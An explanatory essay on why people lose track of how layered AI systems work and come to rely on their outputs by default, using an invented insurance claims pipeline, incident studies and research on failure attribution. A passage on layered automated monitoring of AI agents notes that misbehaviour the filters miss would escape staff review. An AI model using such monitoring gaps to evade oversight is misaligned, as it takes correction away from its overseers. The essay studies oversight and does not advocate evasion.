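# Why people lose track of how complex AI systems work, and why organisations then trust the outputs by default

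## Mental models, trust and reliance: the terms and a running example

Many organisations now give routine decisions to systems that combine several AI models with databases and ordinary software. One model might read a document, another look up the rules that apply, and a third draft a decision. The people who run such a system rarely have an accurate picture of the whole, and when it produces a strange result, someone has to investigate to find out why. Yet most of its outputs go through unchecked. Default trust is the practice of accepting outputs unless something prompts a check. It long predates AI. Ships' crews have trusted navigation systems this way, and shop staff have trusted their tills. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), sociology and organisational safety have each tried to explain it.

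*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) presents a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of people who use AI at work reported relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of it. Only 46% of the public at large were willing to trust AI systems. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025). The first two figures cover a different group from the third, so they can't be subtracted from one another. Still, they suggest that "trust" is a loose word for this reliance, since many people probably act on outputs that they would not say they trust.

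### What a mental model is for

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system's parts produce its behaviour. Psychologists and engineers have used the term for decades without agreeing on what it covers. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) found surprisingly few explicit definitions, and worried that research on the subject might report only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They therefore defined mental models by their purposes, drawing on the work of the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who had named three: predicting what a system will do, finding the causes of what it did, and working out which action would change it. In the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers still use the term interchangeably with related ones such as "folk theory", and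 study it by methods whose results are hard to compare. Defining mental models by purpose at least gives researchers abilities to test: predicting, explaining and changing what a system does.

People can often predict what a system will do without being able to explain it or intervene correctly. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, describes the anthropologist Willett Kempton's interviews with people about their home heating. Some thought of the thermostat as a valve, like a car's accelerator, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. In most household systems, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the setting only fixes the target temperature. A person with the valve picture still predicts correctly that turning the dial up will warm a cold house. But their explanation is wrong, and if they turn the dial far up to warm the house faster, it warms no faster and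 the fuel bill rises. Kempton also looked at thermostat records from real homes and found patterns of use that fitted each picture.

People can also keep predicting what a device will do after they can no longer explain how it works. Gentner reports that people who grow familiar with a device stop working through its operation in their heads every time and instead recall how it behaved before. This is quick and usually right, but it becomes less reliable if someone alters the device.

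Explaining and intervening matter most when something breaks. In an experiment by Kieras and Bovair that Gentner cites, people who knew how a simulated device worked diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who knew only the steps for operating it. Her other example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators saw a high pressure reading for the reactor's coolant water, took it to mean that there was too much coolant, and pumped large amounts out. The coolant level was in fact dangerously low, and the pressure was high because the water was turning to steam. A mental model that is good enough for ordinary days may contain nothing about such states. Gary Klein and his colleagues learned roughly this from a field study of eight petrochemical operators. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* recounts that they first defined a mental model as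 an understanding of how something works, and then had to add how it fails and what the workarounds are.

Sanchez and colleagues give an example from current AI. A programmer may believe that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software by itself) cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells a version-control program what to leave out. The agent's everyday behaviour need not contradict this belief, and the programmer may unknowingly be sending sensitive data to an outside company.

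### Understanding, reliability, trust and reliance

Understanding a system means having a mental model that supports all three uses. Knowing its reliability means knowing how often it is right, and on which tasks. The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is acting on an output, whatever one believes about it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely, and people act on that intention if workload, time and other constraints permit. Because so many other factors affect this process, any two of understanding, knowledge of reliability, trust and reliance can fail to match.

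A householder who holds the valve model may know from twenty winters that the furnace is reliable without understanding how it works. An engineer who has just built a new machine understands it but does not yet know how reliable it is. People can also trust without understanding. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role. Few of the people who trust a bridge engineer could follow the calculations.

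Thom Hawkins, a project officer with the US Army, illustrates reliance without understanding with a family story in an article for the Modern War Institute. His mother took a paperback to the till, and the cashier told her that it cost over a thousand dollars. When she said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and gestured at the monitor. Hawkins calls the general habit "unearned trust", but it isn't clear that the cashier trusted the price at all, since the job was to scan the book and report the number on the screen.

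*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers each described one programming task, the AI tool they used and how they judged the result. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the code was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable association with how they had evaluated the code. Only 3% of the accounts mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. These are recollections of single episodes, and people may check more than they report, but they fit the idea that people can be much more confident in a tool than the evidence about its errors justifies.

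People also rely on tools they know are unreliable. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students. One said that AI makes mistakes but that they used it "way more than I probably should", because they could do so without anyone judging them. The students as a group trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, so they did not rely most on the source they trusted most. Eight people is a tiny sample, but a similar gap appears in the 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, while 46% did not trust their accuracy.

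Despite its name, default trust is a form of reliance, because the term describes what an organisation does with AI outputs. The people relying on those outputs may feel anything from faith to resignation.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See also supply the common standard for whether trust is appropriate. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

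Calibration alone is a coarse measure, so Lee and See add two more, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if a machine goes from excellent to mediocre and its user's trust hardly changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts some functions of the system more than others, according to what each can do, and temporal specificity is high when trust follows the system's capability as it changes from moment to moment.

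None of this strictly requires understanding. Lee and See divide the information that trust can be based on into performance (what the automation does, including its record), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers made it). Someone who knows only the record can still be well calibrated, but according to the research they review, trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be volatile.

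Calibrated trust does not by itself ensure good decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice, distinguishes trust from appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and its user believes exactly this. The user's trust is calibrated, but if the user accepts every answer, that includes every wrong one, and knowing the 99% figure does not help the user identify which answers are wrong.

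### An invented insurer

Imagine an insurer that handles 2,000 home-insurance claims a day. The company is invented. Every claim passes through five steps, each of which an AI model drives:

- Intake turns the claimant's letter, forms and photographs into a short record.
- Retrieval finds the policy clauses that bear on the record.
- Assessment takes the record and the clauses and produces a decision with reasons.
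- An automated check compares the decision with the record and the clauses, and sends any conflict to a member of staff.
- Payment transfers the money or sends out a refusal.

Every two weeks, someone changes a model, a prompt (the written instructions given to a model) or a tool (a program a model can call).

The system is wide because many claims are in progress at once, at different steps, and the five steps together generate 10,000 outputs a day. It is fast because claims go through more quickly than staff could read them, and because the system changes some 26 times a year, so a picture of it that was accurate in January may be wrong by February. It is layered because only intake works on what the claimant sent. Every later step, including the check, works on what earlier steps produced. The claims manager could learn little from last year's overall accuracy figure about how any one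 step is performing this fortnight, which is the functional and temporal specificity that Lee and See ask for. If Woods' theorem is right, the manager can't easily make up the difference by learning the whole system either. The theorem, named after the complex systems researcher David Woods, states that any one person's model of a system rapidly loses accuracy as the system grows more complex.

In one claim, a policyholder writes that she noticed a damp patch on her kitchen wall in late February, and that on 3 March the pipe behind it burst and flooded the room. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes damage from gradual leaks. The intake model records the cause as a gradual leak, first noticed in February. The retrieval step uses that record and returns the exclusion for gradual leaks, but not the clause on burst pipes. The assessment model produces a refusal, which is the right decision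 for the record and clause it received. The automated check compares the refusal with the same record and clause and finds no conflict. The payment step closes the claim with no payment and sends a letter that cites the exclusion.

She complains, and the claims manager asks why the system refused her claim. The refusal letter correctly states that the policy excludes gradual damage, but that doesn't explain the error. The manager wants to know what would have had to be different for the insurer to pay her. A correct intake record would probably have been enough. Retrieving both clauses, or checking her original letter, might also have been enough.

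The intake record may have come out wrong because a colleague shortened the intake prompt nine days before her claim arrived, so that the model now gives only one cause for each claim and tends to pick the earliest event in the letter. To find out, somebody has to run her letter through the old and new prompts several times each, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input. This is causal reconstruction, which means finding out after the fact which inputs, steps and parts produced an output. If the new prompt caused the error, the model had already processed about 18,000 other claims with it by the day hers came in.

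The manager could have correctly predicted that the system would pay most claims for burst pipes, but that did not help to explain this refusal. Without the reconstruction, the manager might well have rewritten the assessment instructions, because the refusal came from assessment, and missed the fault, which was elsewhere.

Nobody at the insurer looked at the claim until she complained. One explanation for this kind of default is that people who monitor a machine that is nearly always right stop watching it closely. An economic explanation is that checking takes time and money, so an organisation is better off leaving most outputs unchecked when catching the errors would be worth less than the checks. Some sociologists hold that people can act in a complex world only if trust stands in for understanding. Niklas Luhmann distinguished this trust, which people choose knowing the risk, from confidence,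 which they hold without considering alternatives. A fourth explanation is organisational drift, in which the insurer drops one check, nothing bad follows, the reduced checking comes to seem normal, and in time the insurer drops another.

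## Why wide, fast and layered systems exceed anyone's mental model

According to Woods' theorem, as a system becomes more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". An agent here is anyone who has to work with the system. The quotation is from the report on STELLA, a workshop that the SNAFUcatchers consortium (Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University) ran in New York in March 2017.

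Despite its name, this is an observation from field studies, not a theorem. It has no unit for complexity or accuracy, so nobody can say how fast "rapidly" is. The Ohio State researchers had spent weeks at the partner companies watching engineers deal with failures, and each company then brought one failure to the workshop. Every failure had surprised experienced engineers, mostly because of a dependency between parts that they hadn't known about. A common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way."

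This is good evidence that experts' mental models have gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps grow as systems become more complex, because the workshop looked only at cases where something had gone wrong and had no simple systems for comparison. But there are separate reasons to expect the gaps to grow.

### The line of representation

The SNAFUcatchers report starts its explanation with a "line of representation" between people and the software and hardware they run, made up of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. Nobody sees or touches anything below the line, so engineers infer what the machines are doing from the logs they read, the commands they type and the responses they get.

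Engineers usually don't notice that they are making inferences about the system. They can go on believing an inference long after the system has changed, and the screen may look the same as before. The consortium therefore expects every operator's mental model to be incomplete, wrong in places and soon out of date. To work on the system together, engineers also need a fair idea of how their colleagues picture it.

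At the insurer, the claims manager's screen might show the decision on each claim, the reasons for it and the policy clause. For the burst-pipe claim, these all agreed, but the screen did not show that the policyholder's letter described two events.

### Width, speed and layering

As a system gets wider, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and that count includes every pair twice. The insurer's five steps make 10 pairs, while a system of 20 parts has 190. If failures can depend on three parts at once, five parts still make only 10 trios, but 20 parts make 1,140.

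SNAFUcatchers found no single root cause in any of its cases. Each failure came from several weaknesses that had sat in the system for weeks or months and then combined. It took a similar combination for the claim to be wrongly refused: a shortened prompt, a letter that mentioned two events, and a retrieval step that looked only for clauses matching the record.

These counts are upper limits, and in a well-designed system most pairs of parts never affect each other. But someone has to know which pairs are safe to ignore. In one of the STELLA incidents, a log-processing program that was running badly made even simple commands on the main server extremely slow, and the engineers considered that program only late in their search.

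Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a current measure of width. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That many agents form about 450 million pairs, though most agents presumably work on unrelated tasks, so far fewer pairs must interact. Even ignoring interactions, a person who spent one minute looking at what each agent was doing would need 500 hours to check them all once.

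Fast change would be a problem even in a small system, because a mental model goes out of date when the system changes. Suppose the claims manager needs three working days to learn what one change has done. One change a fortnight would take up three of the manager's ten working days. If each of the five steps changed every fortnight, the manager would need 15 working days to keep up, and would fall further behind each fortnight.

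Engineers can rarely leave a system alone, and SNAFUcatchers estimates that most internet platforms would stop running within weeks without their continuous work. The report includes a remark that the engineers' collective skill lies "in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". That seems right, but updating takes time too. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the company. Review is one of the main ways programmers learn what their colleagues have changed. If code arrives faster than people can read it, they must either let it queue or read it less carefully.

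Systems also act faster than anyone can follow. The Business Times article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 370 every second. People could not have screened actions at that speed, so the company added another layer, an automated monitor that checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

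Each layer removes evidence by passing a summary to the one above, and a summary is useful because it leaves things out. If a second policyholder really had a slow leak, noticed it in February, and wrote to the insurer only about that, the intake model would record her claim as a gradual leak first noticed in February, just as it recorded the burst-pipe claim.

Once two different letters have become the same record, later steps that use only the record can't treat them differently. The assessment model must refuse both claims or pay both, so it will be wrong about one. A more capable model in the automated check wouldn't help, because its input would still lack the fact that distinguishes the two claims. On the manager's screen, a mistaken refusal looks the same as a correct refusal for gradual damage.

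Anthropic's monitoring also has layers. Mint reports that a second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. They may well be the right 50, but if an agent misbehaved in a way the filters didn't recognise, staff who relied on these cases would have no reason to change their view of how the agents behave.

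With enough time, an engineer can learn a very wide system that doesn't change, much as taxi drivers learn a city. If the system changes quickly, the engineer's knowledge of some parts goes out of date while they are still learning the rest. If it is also layered, much of what they would learn from is hidden.

### Rules that nobody wrote

All of this applies to ordinary software, and the STELLA incidents involved no AI models. Learned models add a further difficulty because their makers never write down the rules the models end up following. When a programmer writes a rule such as "refuse claims over a certain age", anyone can read it in the code, and the programmer may remember the reason for it. The engineers who make a language model choose its design, training data and training procedure. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs, and no engineer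 picks any one of those numbers for a reason.

The insurer's intake model tends to choose the earliest event in a letter. The shortened prompt doesn't tell it to, and the colleague who shortened the prompt didn't intend it, so there is no written rule to look up or author to ask. People can discover the tendency by experiment, as biologists do with an organism's behaviour, and researchers who study the insides of models can sometimes find part of the mechanism.

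### Programs as theories in people's heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that much of what matters about ordinary programs is also not written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that a programmer's main product is a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are by-products.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each piece of code corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change the program when it has to do something new. These abilities are close to the uses of a mental model that Rasmussen named, but Naur's programmer also knows the reasons behind the design.

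His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and another tried to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code with notes, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the original group. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, and it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

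Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. Programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed its faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced group solved easily.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can go on running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone, because having the theory means recognising when a new situation resembles an old one, which he thought no set of written rules could capture.

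This last claim seems too strong. Programmers do take over abandoned code, and Naur himself accepted that a new team might, with great effort, form a theory that differed from the original. Two cases, which he knew at first or second hand, can't prove that something is impossible. They do show that capable people can read everything the builders wrote and still misunderstand the design.

### Cognitive debt

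Naur assumed that a program's builders would at least begin with a theory of it. In 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, used his idea to describe what may happen when AI agents do much of the building. Programmers already used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later work harder. Storey uses another existing term, cognitive debt, for the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works. Some programmers call this comprehension debt. A team can have a lot of it even when the code is clean and readable, if nobody on the team understands the code.

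Storey's example is a team of students who built a software product in a course she taught. They worked fast, and by the seventh or eighth week they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

This evidence comes from one team, and its teacher made the diagnosis. Storey grants that the code may also have been messy, so it's hard to tell how much of the trouble the mess caused. She also doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, and students were losing track of their own projects long before AI could write code for them.

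The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he had been asking AI for entire new features and accepting them without reviewing how they worked. This went surprisingly well, but it left him without a clear picture of what his own projects could do or how they did it. Although the software kept working, as Naur's dead programs did, each new feature became harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

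Some of Storey's readers replied that this was just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made software much easier to produce without making it equally easy to understand, so even a disciplined team must now deliberately hold back. This is plausible, but so far the evidence is mostly programmers' self-reports.

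### A trial of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on a narrower question, whether people who build something with AI's help understand what they have used. The 52 participants were programmers who used the Python programming language at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python code library that lets a program run several tasks at once. They had to learn Trio and had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could consult an AI chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce a full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

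In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. To prevent this, the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. A summary of Anthropic's account of the trial, *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster,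 partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask it.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical participant hit three errors without AI and one with it. More of the errors in the group without AI also came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the concepts the quiz covered. SNAFUcatchers similarly describes failures in whole systems as pointers to where people's understanding is weak.

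From the recordings, the researchers also sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
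| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. Asking questions may preserve understanding, but the groups were tiny and not randomly assigned. Programmers who like to understand things may simply ask more questions and also do better in quizzes. The trial gives reasonable evidence that having the assistant reduced learning on average, but only a hint about how to avoid this.

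Shen and Tamkin's study lasted about an hour, tested people immediately afterwards, and used a chat assistant that is now old. They expect a larger effect from agents that do the whole job, since these require even less of the user, but they didn't test any. Learning a small software library is also very different from keeping track of a company's systems over several years.

A manager may not be able to tell from the finished work who has understood it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that a programmer who uses AI instead of practising can produce the same output as one who uses it to practise better. Yao also linked users to the rosters of two international contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting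 people who had acquired the skill and screening out those who had let AI replace their practice. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that organisations would have to test people's understanding separately from their output.

### Nobody ever understood the whole system

No single person has ever understood a large system. Airlines, banks and telephone companies ran for decades on software that thousands of people had written. Woods' theorem is consistent with this because it concerns a single agent's model. Storey also accepts this, writing that the theory of a program is usually scattered in fragments across many minds, perhaps thousands.

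When knowledge of a system was divided among people, most parts still had someone who could explain why they were as they were, and others knew whom to ask. In Naur's monitoring case, the programmers at customers' sites could take their problems to the group that had been there from the start. In the STELLA incidents, one or two engineers usually began the work and then called in colleagues, or experts noticed the trouble and joined in unasked. Each had an incomplete picture, but by comparing their pictures they could revise them quickly, and together they worked out what none of them had known.

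The arrangement worked best within each part and worst between parts, where nobody was in charge. Most of the dependencies that surprised the STELLA engineers were between parts. The arrangement also weakened when people retired or changed jobs. Organisations have always run on partial understanding, as the objection says, but the objection depends on each part having an expert, and an AI-built part may not have one.

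Suppose the claims manager looks for the expert on the intake step. The colleague who shortened the prompt can explain the purpose of the change, but not why the model became more likely to pick the earliest event. Engineers at the company that supplied the model can describe how they trained it, but they have never seen the insurer's letters and didn't choose that behaviour either. Now suppose a coding agent wrote the program that passes records from intake to retrieval, and an employee accepted it without reading it. In Naur's terms, that program was never alive, because no one has ever held its theory.

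Perhaps the AI could be the expert. Storey lists AI agents among the places where a team's theory now resides, along with people, documents, tests, conversations and tools. A coding agent can read a program far faster than a new employee, answer questions about it and propose changes, which is much of what Naur asked of someone with a theory. Naur believed that only people could have one, because recognising resemblances, as people do with faces or tunes, can't be reduced to written rules. That was a good argument against the rule-following programs of 1985, but it is much weaker against learned models, which recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written the rules for doing so.

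Still, an agent that explains existing code is much like Naur's second group of compiler programmers, who had read all the documentation but misjudged the design. It may give a sensible reason for a design choice that someone made for another reason, or for none. Its explanation also reaches the manager as text on a screen, like everything else that crosses the line of representation. The agent's usefulness also seems to depend on what its user already knows. In a study of how people use its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that the more understanding a worker brings, the more good work the agent can do.

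If the manager asked an agent about the burst-pipe claim, the agent might well suggest that the new prompt was the cause. Somebody would still have to run the letter through both prompts to check.

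## What it costs to work out causes afresh each time

Running the burst-pipe letter through both prompts is only one part of causal reconstruction. Somebody first has to notice that an output is wrong. They then gather records of how it was produced, think of possible causes and rule most of them out. Next they try to reproduce the fault, and confirm the cause by changing it and checking whether the fault disappears. In practice, investigators move back and forth between these steps, and the incidents from the STELLA workshop show how easily engineers can lose time at each.

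### Three searches from the STELLA workshop

At one of the companies, a group of servers that normally started without trouble was starting extremely slowly, and even listing files on the main server took minutes. SNAFUcatchers reports that the engineers found nothing unusual in any of the servers and no problem on the internal network. They then rerouted the network to start the system from a backup server. This seemed to work until the backup also slowed down, and the company began preparing for a major outage.

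Switching to the backup was a sensible test, because the backup should have stayed fast if the main server was faulty. But the slowdown took a while to return, so at first the test wrongly suggested that the main server was at fault.

The fault was in Logstash, a program that collected log messages from the main server but was accepting them only intermittently. Unsent messages piled up until the main server's own logging began to stall. This would normally have done much less harm, but the server also ran snoopy, a program that records every command an operator types. Each command had to wait until snoopy logged it or gave up. When the engineers stopped Logstash, the system finished starting.

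The company had installed snoopy partly to help people review incidents. An engineer who knew that commands waited for the log might have suspected the logging straight away, but anyone else had little reason to look at a program that only received messages from the server.

In another incident, the engineers had a record that was wrong. Travis CI, a service that hundreds of teams at the company used to build and test code automatically, had become unresponsive. According to an alert, the build machines couldn't handle their jobs, so the engineers looked there. They deleted a few dead machines, then shut down all the machines and restarted the service, which seemed stable for a while. They raised the limit on how many machines could work at once, which didn't help. Another restart seemed to solve the problem until the same alert came back, and they went through much the same steps again.

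Eventually the team noticed errors involving RabbitMQ, the program that carries messages between the parts of Travis CI. The outside provider that hosted it had recently had a capacity problem in the same data centre. Yet the console showed RabbitMQ as healthy, and the provider assured the team that it wasn't the cause. The team moved to a new copy of RabbitMQ anyway. They normally made such changes through Travis CI, which wasn't working, so they had to use a fallback. Once the new copy had worked through the backlog, the service ran as expected.

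This is decent evidence that the old copy, or something about where it ran, was at fault. But restarting the service had also seemed to fix the problem, so a fix is stronger evidence if it lasts. The team never got useful feedback from the provider and could confirm only roughly where the fault was, not what had gone wrong.

A fault can also cut people off from the information they need to find it. In the third incident, engineers changed the instructions for building a single test server, and an automatic process began applying the change to several hundred others. The change installed a version of the web server program Apache that failed to start. Some of the monitoring tools depended on Apache, so the engineers lost them while trying to recover. More servers were failing every ten minutes, so they had to ask "how many machines could we lose as we diagnose the issue?"

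In all three incidents, people noticed the problem quickly because the systems slowed down or stopped. But the insurer's system kept working normally, so nobody had a reason to investigate the refusal until the policyholder complained.

Reproducing the fault is also harder at the insurer, because the intake model can give different outputs for the same letter. Suppose the manager runs the letter through the model ten times with each prompt, and the model records a gradual leak seven times with the new prompt and once with the old one. The new prompt has probably made the error much more common. If those rates are typical, about six out of every seven such errors would not have happened under the old prompt, but the manager can't be certain that this policyholder's error was one of the six.

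### When a mental model is worth keeping

All this work takes less time for someone who already has an accurate mental model of the system. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when keeping that model up to date is worth the time.

Suppose that learning the insurer's system takes M = 40 hours, and that what a person has learned stays accurate for T weeks. Staff have q = 2 questions a week about why the system did something. Each takes c = 0.5 hours to answer with a current mental model and R = 6 hours without one. Keeping the mental model costs M/T + qc hours a week, while working out every answer afresh costs qR. Keeping it therefore pays when

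M/T + qc < qR.

If the system stays the same for half a year (T = 26), maintaining the mental model takes about 2.5 hours a week and working out causes afresh takes 12. If it changes every fortnight (T = 2), maintaining the model takes 21 hours a week and working afresh still takes 12. The two take equal time when T = M/(q(R − c)), which is about 3.6 weeks here. The insurer changes something every two weeks, so on these figures it saves time by letting its staff's understanding lapse, and this can happen without anyone being lazy or careless.

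A change rarely makes everything a person knows worthless, and this matters a lot to the result. If catching up with a change takes 24 hours (the three working days supposed earlier for the claims manager) rather than 40, keeping the mental model takes 13 hours a week, only one more than working afresh. Below 22 hours per change, keeping it takes less time. It also takes less time with the full 40 hours of relearning if there are at least four questions a week. However, if Woods' theorem is right, M probably rises as a system becomes more complex.

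The calculation also assumes that staff ask two questions a week either way, which they probably wouldn't. With a current mental model, it makes sense to ask any question whose answer is worth more than half an hour of work. Without one, the answer has to be worth more than six hours. Suppose the manager notices that refusals for water damage have risen slightly since March, and guesses that knowing why would be worth two hours. Without a current mental model, the manager wouldn't ask, and the insurer couldn't measure what it lost by not knowing the answer, though it could count the hours it saved on the investigation.

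It's also hard to know how useful an answer will be before you have it. The burst-pipe complaint looked like a dispute about one kitchen, and a busy manager might reasonably have paid the claim without investigating. But the cause was a prompt that the system had already used on about 18,000 other claims.

Instead of waiting for complaints, the insurer could have people compare every letter with the decision. At ten minutes for each of its 2,000 daily claims, that would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time reviewers. Finding out why a decision was wrong would take additional time. Rereading the 18,000 earlier claims would take another 3,000 hours, although the manager could cut this sharply by starting with refusals that cite gradual leaks.

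### Can AI find the faulty step?

AI could change this calculation by lowering R. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can read the log of a failed run by a team of AI agents and identify the agent and step at fault, a task they call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

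They define the fault to look for as a decisive error. An agent's mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that one action been corrected and the later steps followed from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. In the burst-pipe claim, the decisive error is the one in the intake record, assuming that a correct record would have led to payment.

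Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and judging which correction would have made each run succeed. They needed 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy Zhang and colleagues got from AI was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer work has improved a good deal on this. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a model start from the visible failure and trace back which steps supplied the information behind it. The model then works forward, marking where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where one corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From this it shortlists at most four suspect steps and judges,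 for each, whether correcting it would have saved the run. This is meant to avoid blaming a step that merely passed on an earlier mistake, as the insurer's assessment step did.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a different method on the same benchmark, mostly with more recent models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports results from simply asking recent models. The short logs below average about nine steps and come from automatically assembled teams of agents. The long ones come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, and some run to 130 steps.

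| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, in the comparison by Liao and colleagues | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, with Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues, asking Claude Opus 5 directly | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

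Small differences between these rows mean little. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only about 28 long logs, in which one more correct answer would add almost four points. But the results are fairly consistent overall, with AI now finding the exact step about half the time in short logs and a third of the time in long ones. In *CatchBench* (2026), a separate test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50%.

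Models may be able to do better than their answers suggest. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as the models read the logs. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model itself. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the classifier had learned from labelled failures.

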